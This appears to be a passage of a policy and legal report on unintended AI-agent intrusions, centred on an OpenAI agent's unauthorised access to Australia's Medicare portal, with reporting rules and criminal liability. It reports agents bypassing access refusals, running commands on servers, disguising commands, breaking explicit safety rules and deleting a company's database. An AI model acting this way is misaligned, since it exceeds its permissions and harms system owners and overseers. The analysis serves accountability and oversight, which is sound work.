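The intent field should start at "not yet known" for the same reason. VERIS already has an "unknown" value for motive, but recording a failed attempt in ASD's grid means labelling it malicious.

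## Arguments for and against a separate category

The case for treating unintended agent access separately draws on the Australian government's review, OpenAI's statements and press commentary. It has five premises:

1. No intruder has a motive, so responses designed for an adversary misfire.
2. The developer holds the evidence, and the victim may never notice the access.
3. A flaw in one model can affect many organisations at once.
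4. Stopping the access takes changes to the model as well as to the website.
5. Existing procedures failed to recognise the wider importance of the Medicare case.

All five arguments are at least partly true, but each supports a separate category in only some of the term's five senses: a statistical code, a legal definition, a reporting trigger, a response plan or a criminal offence.

### No intruder with a motive

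Security teams care about motive because it helps them predict what an intruder will do next. A thief who has found one payroll file will look for the payment system. A spy will try to leave a hidden way back in, so responders sometimes watch quietly before locking the spy out. Watching quietly makes little sense with a research agent, because its operators usually have no reason to hide and a phone call to them may end the access.

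Agencies also consider attackers' motives when deciding which systems to protect. A spy has little use for medicine statistics that anyone can request, so it makes sense for an agency with a limited budget to protect its payment systems first. But people send AI research agents to the portals that hold such statistics. PM&C advised agencies to assess how autonomous threats may change "targeting patterns and attack pathways".

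Much of the work after an intrusion is the same whoever caused it. Services Australia had to find the flaw, close it and establish what the agent had read, as it would have after a criminal attack. Agents can also behave like adversaries when nobody wants them to, as some did in the Hugging Face attack when they disguised their commands. A team would take a serious risk if it skipped the search for hidden files because nobody meant any harm.

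Procedures designed for an adversary work poorly mainly after responders learn who ran the agent and why. This supports a separate branch in the response plan from that point. It also supports a separate code in incident statistics, because an agency deciding which websites to protect needs to know what agents target. It does not support a new offence, since the lack of a motive makes punishment harder to justify.

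### Evidence in the developer's hands

Services Australia did not notice the unauthorised access for almost three months. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and that the two organisations the company managed to reach had not noticed either. PM&C concluded that developers can see their models' capabilities and behaviour better than anyone else can.

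AI developers do not always disclose the incidents they find. Hashim (2026) reports in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that Google's models hacked other companies in May. Google discovered this in July but disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. On 16 September, OpenAI published a misalignment reporting framework that it said favoured disclosure even when an incident's significance was uncertain. It disclosed several incidents that day but left out the Medicare breach, which it had reported to Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI may have been giving the agency time to repair the portal, which is normal practice with security flaws, but outsiders could not tell whether this was the reason.

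Human hackers also go unnoticed, and their victims often learn of the intrusion from the police or a security company. Human hackers do not record their intrusions, but an AI company often has a full record of what its agent did, and a government can require the company to search that record and report what it finds.

The premise is too narrow because it names only the developer. If a small firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer sees none of the activity. A duty to report should therefore fall on whoever holds the agent's records. Victims also sometimes detect the intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI came forward.

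This is the best argument for a reporting trigger and the legal definition it needs. A statistical code would not help, because an agency cannot assign a code to an intrusion it has not noticed. Australia has not yet created a reporting trigger. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the Rapid Review's recommendation on reporting sets no rule or start date. National AI standards expected in 2027 may require AI firms to report when they mistakenly hack other companies, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

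### One model, many victims

On 14 September 2026 Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, told a summit in Canberra that Australia had an early warning system for cyber threats but had not yet formalised one for AI (Xinhua, *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats*, 2026). Services Australia had already received OpenAI's email, and told ASD about it the day after the speech.

An early warning is useful only if the same thing is likely to happen elsewhere. That was likely in this case, since OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations. Hashim notes that Transluce's evidence of OpenAI agents trying to hack websites runs from 6 March to 16 September, so the behaviour was not limited to one week in June.

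Ordinary software flaws also affect many organisations at once. In 2021 researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a component that programs use to keep logs, which exposed organisations around the world. Security agencies handled it with their existing alert systems. Organisations could check whether they used Log4j, but a website owner cannot check whether somebody else's model tends to bypass access refusals, and it might try any public site next.

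The evidence that a single model is to blame is weaker. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all the out-of-scope actions in the British tests, but its share depends partly on how many runs each model had. The test conditions were also unusual. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the testers had disabled the developers' safety classifiers, the filters meant to prevent misuse for hacking.

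One developer's practices can affect many organisations, whether or not a single model is at fault. This supports requiring the developer to tell a central body as well as each victim. If OpenAI had only written to the agencies separately, each might have filed one modest incident, and nobody in government would have seen the pattern. The same reasoning supports a code that lets analysts link cases involving the same developer.

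### Action on the model as well as the website

Repairing the Medicare portal protects that portal, but not the next website that an agent tries when it cannot find a figure. In its notice on the gym booking case, the Australian Signals Directorate therefore advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to keep a person reviewing their actions. It also advised organisations that build online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate login checks.

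The operator can sometimes act quickly. CIR Magazine reports that the British testers contained their incident within about an hour. Services Australia could have closed its portal but could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from going elsewhere.

A lasting fix is harder. OpenAI's switch to stored web pages works in research environments, but it would make many products useless because customers buy agents partly for their ability to use the live web. The developer has to train a model to stop when an action is prohibited without teaching it to give up at every error message.

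Incidents involving agents do need action at both ends, but this supports a separate category less than the other premises do. Police have long shut down criminals' servers while victims patched their own machines, and ASD advised both sides in one short notice, all without a new class of incident. The need for action at both ends does support adding a step to the response plan for staff to contact the agent's operator at once. Services Australia took twelve days to take up OpenAI's offer of a briefing. The agent had finished months earlier, but twelve days would be far too long if an agent were still at work.

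### The Rapid Review's finding on novelty

The most direct official evidence for a new category is PM&C's finding that the government had designed its procedures for malicious activity, not for recognising incidents of this kind. Uncertainty about the novelty of the Medicare access delayed consideration of its policy, regulatory and strategic implications.

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review call for recommendations on reporting AI-driven cyber incidents, vulnerabilities identified by AI, and AI safety incidents related to cyber security. The Medicare case fitted all three categories, because an agent carried out the intrusion, found a flaw in the portal, and departed from what its developer wanted. Services Australia's staff treated the case as a vulnerability, the label least likely to bring it to a minister's attention.

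OpenAI's claim that the Australian Medicare portal breach was "a new kind of cyber incident" has some merit. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes it as the first publicly disclosed case of an agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

But the general problem was already known in Canberra before OpenAI's email arrived in September. The country's cyber agency had published a notice on 24 July about the Hugging Face break-in and another on 11 August about the gym case (ASD, 2026). In these cases, agents had broken into systems or exploited them in ways their operators had not intended. The Medicare case was new mainly because the victim was a government, which had to decide what to do about a foreign company.

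The response may have been slow because Services Australia handled incidents poorly in general. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that auditors had found its arrangements only "partly effective", two years before it had to deal with a rogue agent. Services Australia and ASD also helped PM&C conduct the Rapid Review, and both look better if the slow response is blamed on novelty. This justifies some caution about the finding, but not dismissing it, since PM&C also criticised how agencies shared information.

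Staff who opened the email on 11 September would have read that an OpenAI model had made the server carry out instructions. With a procedure for agent incidents, they could have called ASD, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute that afternoon. The Coordinator and the Institute would then have learned of the incident about eight days sooner. The procedure would have made no difference to the nearly 83 days before the email arrived.

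A simpler rule, to escalate whenever an outsider runs commands on a government server, would have alerted ASD and the Coordinator just as fast. It probably would not have alerted the AI Safety Institute, whose staff are most likely to ask what else the model has done. The finding therefore supports adding to the response plan, though a page or two might be enough. It does not by itself support a reporting trigger, because this part of the failure happened after the report arrived.

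### The same damage, whoever causes it

Critics of a new category can argue that the harm from a breach doesn't depend on who or what caused it. A patient whose records leak loses the same privacy whether a criminal or an AI agent opened the file. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's main database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The company would have lost the same data if an employee had deleted it.

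A good objection to having different thresholds for different culprits is that patients might be told about a theft by a gang but not about the same access by an AI agent. If the law already requires an organisation to notify people of a breach, an agent's involvement should not weaken that duty.

But authorities often classify identical damage by its cause to help prevent more of it. Fire investigators separate arson from faulty wiring because the police deal with one and electricians with the other. A statistical code for agent access would serve the same purpose. The objection also doesn't affect the reason for the reporting trigger, which is that the developer knows things the victim does not.

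### Ordinary security failings

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI's cyber security was "woeful" and that the company could easily have prevented the hacks, perhaps just by disconnecting the computer from the internet. The victims had failings too. SBS reported that Anthropic's models had got into real systems through weak passwords and other basic techniques. If ordinary carelessness by the AI companies and the victims explains these cases, a new category may only distract people from fixing it.

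The Australian government has given its own agencies similar advice. A 2026 Department of Home Affairs advisory, described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, told them to repair long-neglected security fundamentals and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. Digital Watch, in *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, interprets the advisory as treating advanced AI as an accelerant for existing weaknesses rather than a wholly new category of risk. However, the advisory mainly addresses attackers who use AI to move faster, and says little about unauthorised access that happens without an attacker.

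Poor security explains how the agent could get in, but not why an agent looking up spending on skin medicines ran commands on a server. A better-built portal would have stopped the agent, which might then have succeeded somewhere else. Walsh's argument matters more for blame, since a company that could have prevented an intrusion cheaply has less excuse for allowing it.

The objection also raises a fair question about cost. A code costs almost nothing to keep, even if better security makes such incidents rare, but a reporting trigger is expensive because somebody has to watch for the condition and investigate each alarm. If the money came from an agency's repair budget, the agency should probably do the repairs first. But most of the expense would fall on AI companies, which have to search their agents' records, so a trigger would take little money away from repairs.

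### Whether the label excuses the company

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a media release in which the Prime Minister described "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". Several critics think such language lets the company behind the agent escape blame. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that an AI system cannot take independent actions. An expert quoted by Scimex after the Hugging Face break-in warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from institutions. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that she found even the milder word "misaligned" "a bit disingenuous", because developers program their models to overcome obstacles.

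Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has said he will keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa reports his claim that when companies have said a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it following instructions. The public evidence in the Medicare case does not fit this claim, since no one has produced an instruction to run commands on the server. Higgins also infers too much from a post in which Sam Altman mentions a review of agents' internet use, since mentioning a review is not evidence that the agents had no restrictions.

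The PocketOS case gives the critics better support. The company had given its agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke. But the company had also left a digital key that could delete live data within the agent's reach, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation before the deletion. Describing the incident only as an agent going rogue would leave out the decisions that made the deletion possible.

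A separate category does not have to excuse anyone. A tanker's owner can be liable for the clean-up costs of an oil spill even if the spill is classed as accidental. The category's name matters, however, because "rogue agent access" suggests that the software is to blame, whereas "unintended agent access" indicates only that people did not intend the access. An incident record should also name the organisation that ran the agent.

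The danger is greatest with a legal definition. If a statute defines the category as access that no person intended, a company that files a report under it may later cite the filing as proof of its innocence. Parliament could prevent this by specifying that the classification is not evidence about fault. How much the word "unintended" helps a company also depends on the law. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that American consumer protection liability extends to the actions of autonomous agents, while criminal hacking laws may not be so broad.

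### Classifying before anyone knows the intent

Staff often have to classify an intrusion within hours, before they know who is behind it. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face at first thought it was under deliberate attack by another AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later joked that the company had suspected a leading lab because the agent was so sophisticated, and had been right. Delangue named no country in the joke, so the reference to a Chinese lab may be Open Forum's own guess.

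This objection is decisive against any rule that requires the victim to decide on the first day whether the access was intended, and against any response plan with entirely separate procedures for attacks and accidents. A workable plan would start with the same steps for both and use separate ones later.

The objection is much weaker against a duty on developers or operators, who can read the agent's task and instructions. Even they should not have to establish intent before reporting, because that would encourage the kind of delay for which OpenAI apologised. The duty could apply whenever an agent they ran got into a system and they know of no permission for it. Intent would then matter mainly for the statistical code. OpenAI has offered to help develop ways of disclosing AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional".

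### Whether an extra field would do

Someone who accepts all of this might still prefer to add two questions to the existing incident forms, asking whether an AI agent carried out the access and whether any person intended it. Analysts could then combine the answers to count unintended agent access, hijacked agents and deliberate attacks without a category for each.

This design is better for statistics, because a single code forces staff to decide whether a case belongs before they know all the facts. The joint guidance on agents from ASD and its partners has a similar structure, giving agents' behaviour its own heading while keeping it within ordinary cyber security. Security On Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance* summarises the risks in the guidance, listing "behavior risks", which include misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour, alongside excessive privileges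 and insecure design.

A field on a form cannot capture intrusions that nobody has noticed, and it does not oblige an AI company to tell anyone what its agents did. It brings the AI Safety Institute into a response only if a written procedure requires calling the Institute when a particular answer is given. The objection is therefore a good reason not to create a separate statistical code, but it is not a reason to reject the reporting trigger or the response plan.

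### Government systems compared with hospitals and banks

The arguments so far apply equally to a private company's website. A rule only for government systems needs a further reason, and there are four plausible ones.

People depend on public services and often cannot go elsewhere. Smalley and Greig consider the Medicare breach significant partly because most Australians deal with the agency. But a service's importance depends on what it does, and a government may own both a payment system and a website about old bushfires. Someone could die if a private hospital lost its patient records for an afternoon, whereas closing the Medicare statistics portal for a week would inconvenience some researchers. Australia's critical infrastructure law is already based largely on function, and covers certain hospitals and banks.

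Governments also hold classified information, which most companies do not. An agent that reads a classified document may copy it into a foreign company's records, where engineers could open it while investigating the incident. The government would need to warn them quickly not to open it, perhaps without revealing what it says. That calls for a special step in the response plan, but the step would rarely apply, because agencies should not keep classified material on systems that a research agent can reach from the public web. The need for this step also does not justify treating aggregate health statistics differently from a bank's customer accounts.

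Old technology in government is a weaker reason for a separate category. PM&C urges agencies to reduce it, limit the number of systems exposed to the internet and move towards centralised data environments. But Bradshaw warned in the Canberra speech that AI attacks could exploit outdated technology in businesses as well as governments. Agencies can also replace obsolete servers without creating a new category of incident.

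The best reason for treating government systems differently is the risk to relations between states. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) reports that ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings last year, up 80%, and said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies. Given these threats, officials who find an unexplained intruder on a ministry's server may well suspect a hostile government. If the intruder is a company's AI agent researching skin medicines, a hasty accusation could start a diplomatic dispute.

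International law does not normally treat a private company's act as the act of its home state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct if, for example, the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Nothing suggests that the American government directed OpenAI's agents to the Medicare portal.

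A state can also be at fault for what it allows. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty binds them online. The duty would also be hard to apply to the Medicare access, because there is no sign that American officials knew about the access in June, when OpenAI's security team had not yet recorded it.

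The answer could be different if a government ran the agent. AISI, whose test agents acted against real people and organisations in July, is part of the British government. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority. If one of AISI's agents had broken into an Australian ministry, Australia could have argued that Britain itself was responsible, even though nobody in the British government wanted the intrusion.

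These rules make it urgent to find out who ran the agent. They support a step in the response plan where officials check with the major AI companies before blaming another state, and involve the foreign ministry if the operator is abroad. Requiring prompt reporting also means an honest operator can clear up a misunderstanding before it grows. None of this requires a separate offence for access to government computers.

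There is a strong case for applying the same reporting rule to hospitals and banks. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said American hospitals were particularly worried that agents could "go rogue" and expose patients' private information (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Cyber Daily reports that Australia's two main financial regulators have published a paper on resilience to advanced AI, based on discussions with the industry. ASD addressed its misalignment alert to Australian organisations in general, with advice on reducing the risk and using AI securely. According to ANAO, federal government bodies made only 31% of the incident reports that ASD received in 2022–23. That figure covers only reported incidents, but it suggests that a scheme limited to those bodies would miss many others.

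A government-only rule would also be awkward to apply. Australia has both public and private hospitals, so a developer might have to report access to a public hospital's systems but not the same access to a private one's. Agencies also use contractors' servers, and an AI company looking at its agent's records may not know at first who owns the system. The reporting requirement should therefore apply regardless of who owns the system, and the report should include a field for government ownership. If the owner turns out to be a government, the response plan can add calls to security officials and diplomats.

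## Criminal liability when nobody intended the access

Australian law already makes it a crime to break into a computer, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents accessed government systems without authorisation. A prosecution would probably still fail, because a person must have intended the access and in these cases nobody did. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* describes the federal offences in the Criminal Code as technology-neutral and focused on intent and outcome.

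### The Australian offences element by element

Section 478.1 is the basic offence, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that a person caused unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised.

The accused must be a person, which in law includes a company but not an AI agent. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, told Information Age that agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because they have no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor has to show that whoever deployed the agent had both.

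The conduct is easier to prove, because an engineer who starts an agent with a live internet connection probably contributes enough to count as causing the access. A defence lawyer could reply that asking a question about medicine spending is too remote from running commands on a server. Lack of authorisation is also fairly easy to show for the Medicare portal, though whether the data were "restricted" is arguable.

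The case fails on the fault elements. A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge also requires actual awareness, so suspecting that an agent might break in somewhere is not enough. Unintended agent access by definition meets neither requirement, so nearly every case falls outside section 478.1.

Section 477.2, which has a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, looks more promising because it mentions recklessness. It applies to a person who causes a modification of data, knows that the modification is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it impairs the data's reliability, security or operation. The data need not actually be impaired, so even the small test file on the Medicare server might be relevant. But the prosecutor must still prove that somebody knew about an unauthorised modification,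 and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the file when the agent created it. Section 477.1 is even harder to apply because it requires an intention to commit another serious offence, such as fraud.

State law does not cover unintended access either. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the states have similar computer offences, such as those in Part 6 of the New South Wales Crimes Act. These could apply to the NSW crime map and fire service, but the state's basic access offence also requires intention and knowledge.

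Unfortunately, under these rules a company that never monitors its agents runs less risk of committing the offence than one that monitors them closely. If an OpenAI employee had watched the agent run commands on the Medicare server and let it continue, that employee might have had the knowledge the offence requires from that moment on.

### The American and British statutes

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a separate offence to access a federal agency's non-public computers without authorisation, even if the intruder obtains no information. Like the Act's general offence, it covers only someone who accesses the computer "intentionally". Some other provisions punish people who cause damage recklessly or even by accident, but only if they intended the unauthorised access that led to it.

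Robert Morris, the student whose program spread through the early internet, argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even though it chose its targets without him, much as an agent does. OpenAI's legal position is better than his because nobody there meant the research agent to enter the Medicare server.

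Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators". Naming operators as possible defendants would change little by itself, since a company can already be a defendant. The bill would also have to replace or relax the requirement that access be intentional.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes a person who makes a computer perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer. This offence does not seem to cover developers who tell agents to practise hacking, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, because they intend access to practice targets that they are entitled to attack. The Act's offences of recklessly impairing a computer and recklessly causing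 serious damage also require the accused to know that what they did was unauthorised.

In all three countries, therefore, people can be criminally liable for being reckless about the consequences of an intrusion, but not for being reckless about whether one will happen. That made sense when every intrusion began with somebody deciding to break in.

### Recklessness after earlier warnings

Recklessness still matters because a reformed law could make it enough for liability. Under the Australian Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and taking it is unjustifiable in the circumstances they know of. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises the question of recklessness in the July attack and notes that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour.

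A prosecutor in the Medicare case could point to signs from before 19 June. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes OpenAI's agents trying to get into government and university websites without being told to. But outsiders published these findings in September, so they show only that the company could have known about the risk in June, and recklessness requires proof that somebody did know.

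The paper's prediction is better evidence of awareness, but it is general. Staff could know that capable models may one day break out of a test without being aware of a substantial risk that that week's questions about health statistics would end in a break-in. The prosecutor would need internal messages in which staff discussed agents getting round blocks on real websites, and nobody has published any from before the access.

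A week after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, argued that it had been just a matter of time. Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb said that models given security tests without sufficient safeguards will almost certainly "go rogue", and warned that such tests could be very costly legally. PM&C expects advanced systems to go on behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". After the attack and these warnings, a company that connects a similar model to the live internet without close monitoring takes a risk that it can hardly claim not to have seen.

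The evidence of recklessness is weak for the June access and much stronger for anything similar after July. If recklessness were enough for an offence, the later attempts Transluce recorded would interest a prosecutor more than the Medicare case.

### Fault in the company's culture

Large companies can escape criminal liability because no single employee both did the act and had the guilty mind. Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code addresses this by treating a company as having the required fault if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. The prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance with the law.

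"Culture" here includes policies and working practices, and the prosecutor can focus on the part of the company where the events took place. A prosecutor could argue that an OpenAI research team rewarded models for finding answers, gave them live internet access with fewer safeguards than usual, and did not check how they got the answers. That practice could count as tolerating break-ins even if no manager ever discussed one.

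The defence could reasonably reply that the Code refers to a company permitting "the commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody must have committed one. If no employee intended the access, there may have been no offence for the company to permit. The prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a bad culture can establish the company's intention even when no individual intended the access. The wording allows that reading, but prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so there is little case law to support it.

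For offences where negligence is a fault element, the Code allows a court to look at the company's conduct as a whole, including poor supervision or poor internal communication. This rule would suit the Medicare case well, but it does not apply to sections 477.1, 477.2 and 478.1 because negligence is not a fault element of those offences.

### The Rapid Review's eighth recommendation

The Rapid Review's eighth recommendation addresses this gap. According to Bot Mutiny, it asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider two options for reforming the criminal law, in consultation with the Australian Federal Police, Home Affairs and other agencies. The department can explore either or both.

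One option is to attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". This would depend on the AI standards planned for 2027. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says these standards will require companies to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and notify the government quickly of incidents. A company that knowingly ignored these duties could commit a crime even if its agents never broke into any system.

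The other option is a separate "failure to prevent" offence. As quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the recommendation describes a company that is responsible for developing a model "that engages in harmful conduct" and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. On that wording, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended or knew about the conduct.

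The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting this one commits it only to considering the options. It has not published a draft. Dynamic Business reports that Australia would be the first country to create such an offence for AI companies.

### How the bribery offences compare

Failure-to-prevent offences already exist for other kinds of corporate wrongdoing. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Britain later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud. In 2024, Australia added an offence of failing to prevent bribery of foreign officials to its Criminal Code, with the same defence and burden of proof.

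| | Australia's foreign bribery offence | The proposed AI offence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person or company associated with the accused | An AI model |
| What they do | Commit the crime of bribery | Engage in "harmful conduct", not yet defined |
| Why | For the accused company's profit or gain | No purpose specified |
| Precautions | The company must prove adequate procedures | Failure to take reasonable steps is part of the offence |

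The bribery offence holds a company responsible for failing to stop an underlying crime, in which somebody bribed an official with the necessary state of mind. An AI model cannot commit a crime, so the new offence must define what the model has to have done. "Harmful conduct" is too vague, because it could cover a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as an intrusion. A narrower definition could refer to conduct that would be a crime if a person had done it with intent. That would cover the Medicare access but not every mistake an AI system makes.

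A company knows its own safeguards far better than the police do, which is a good reason to make it prove that they were adequate. The recommendation's wording instead suggests that the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate, using records that mostly belong to the company. Parliament could put the burden on the company, as the bribery model does, but then a company that took good precautions could be convicted because it kept poor records of them.

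The proposal also differs in naming the company responsible for developing the model. If a start-up removes a model's safeguards and runs it carelessly, the developer might be the accused even though the start-up made the worst decisions. The offence would be fairer if it applied to whichever company controlled the missing precaution.

### Arguments about the new offence

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke defended reform by saying there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is apt, but it supports a rule narrower than a general duty to prevent harm. A person who kills someone with a gun they carelessly assumed was empty can be guilty of manslaughter, because the danger of guns is obvious and checking is easy. By the same reasoning, a developer should be liable when the danger was obvious and the precaution easy.

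*Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) quotes Avinash Singh, principal lawyer at Astor Legal, as saying that no criminal offence now covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence". The gap is wider for computer intrusions, because the existing offences require more than negligence. Singh nevertheless questions whether criminal law is equipped to hold companies accountable for behaviour that may be unpredictable.

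Unpredictability is a serious objection if the law requires a company to foresee each thing its agent will do. OpenAI could not have known that a question about skin medicines would lead to that particular portal. But precautions such as blocking live internet access or watching for attack commands work without anyone predicting the target. The objection is stronger for harms that no known precaution would have stopped, but a requirement to take *reasonable* steps already excludes those.

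Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, told Dynamic Business that it would be difficult to prove fault and to work out whether harms were foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compared them to workplace safety law. Dynamic Business reported that under that law, unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard can bring criminal charges. But Australia's model workplace safety law makes even ordinary breaches of the main safety duties criminal offences, usually punished by fines. The comparison therefore supports graded penalties more than it supports reserving criminal charges for reckless conduct.

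Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who wanted OpenAI prosecuted, thinks fines will not work because AI companies are so rich. He is clearly right about the existing offence. The two-year maximum prison sentence in section 478.1 converts to a fine of up to 120 penalty units for an individual or 600 for a company. At the June 2026 value of A$330 a unit, a court could have fined OpenAI at most A$198,000 for one offence. The company later spent more than that each day searching its agents' records.

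Walsh wants to make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. The proposed offence would not do this, since the recommendation describes a company's failure and a company cannot go to prison. Parliament could still set heavy fines, as it has for failing to prevent foreign bribery, where the maximum is at least A$33 million and in some cases 10% of annual turnover. Personal liability would deter executives more, but it would be unjust without proof that the executive knew of the risk or was grossly careless about it.

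The proposal could also discourage companies from reporting incidents, because lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible if its report could become the main evidence against it. The Rapid Review separately suggests protecting those who disclose incidents. The two ideas are compatible if the law bars prosecutors from using the report as evidence but lets them prove the same facts from other sources.

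On balance, the case for some criminal liability is good, but the recommendation's wording is too broad. A better offence would apply when a company was reckless or grossly negligent about the risk of serious unauthorised access. Civil penalties could deal with ordinary carelessness, including cases where the damage was slight.

### The possible police referral

When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). He told reporters there would "obviously be legal consequences". While investigations continued, Services Australia declined to tell Information Age whether it would involve the police.

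By 10 November, OpenAI no longer faced the prospect of criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law. It is unclear whether anyone referred the case to the Australian Federal Police, or whether the police considered it and declined to act. The weak case on intention would be reason enough not to prosecute, because federal prosecutors need a reasonable prospect of conviction before they lay charges.

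### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Suppose a prosecutor had charged OpenAI under section 478.1 for the Medicare access.

| Element | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A person caused the access | Staff set the question and ran the agent on the live internet | Probably proved |
| The access was unauthorised | The agent ran commands and read internal files, and OpenAI has admitted the access was not authorised | Proved |
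| The data were restricted | The portal signed in guests automatically but did not offer them its program files | Arguable |
| The accused intended the access | Staff wanted a published spending figure | Not proved, unless the company's culture can supply the intention |
| The accused knew it was unauthorised | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident almost two months later | Not proved |

The prosecutor would also struggle to collect evidence. Sparke Helmore expects problems of jurisdiction and delay when the conduct crosses borders, and here the staff and the agent's logs were outside Australia. OpenAI's cooperation would help, but a company has less reason to cooperate when it is facing charges.

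Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would not have to prove intention or knowledge. They could easily show that OpenAI was responsible for developing the model, so the dispute would be about harm and precautions. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", and OpenAI's lawyers would quote him. The prosecution would fail if "harmful conduct" meant serious injury or loss, but it would satisfy the harm element if the term included any unauthorised access to a computer.

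The prosecutor could cite the stored web pages and stronger monitoring that OpenAI adopted afterwards as evidence that a safer set-up was feasible in June. The defence would answer that the June access came before the July attack made the danger plain, and that adopting a precaution later does not prove it was unreasonable to lack it earlier. A court could reasonably decide either way.

Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June 2026 access would have breached the new laws. The answer depends mostly on a definition of harm that the government has not written. A new offence would be very unlikely to apply to that access anyway, because Australian parliaments rarely make criminal laws retrospective.

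## How responsibility divides between developer, operator and system owner

Lack of intent would probably defeat a prosecution in the Medicare case, but it matters much less in a claim for damages, because a civil court can order a careless company to pay for harm that nobody intended. Civil courts can also divide the damages among several parties, which suits these cases because the model developer, agent provider, operator, system owner and system vendor may all have contributed to one intrusion.

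### Control, foresight and the cost of prevention

A party's share should depend on how far it controlled the step that went wrong, what it knew or ought to have known about the risk, and how easily it could have prevented the harm. Courts already reason this way about negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002 lists much the same factors and adds the social value of the risky activity.

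| Party | What it controls | What it can foresee | A precaution and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds to refusals | The model's general habits, from many runs | Training and testing: expensive, but helps every user |
| Agent provider | The tools, the approval steps and the logs | How the product behaves for its customers | Asking before risky actions: cheap to build, but slows the agent |
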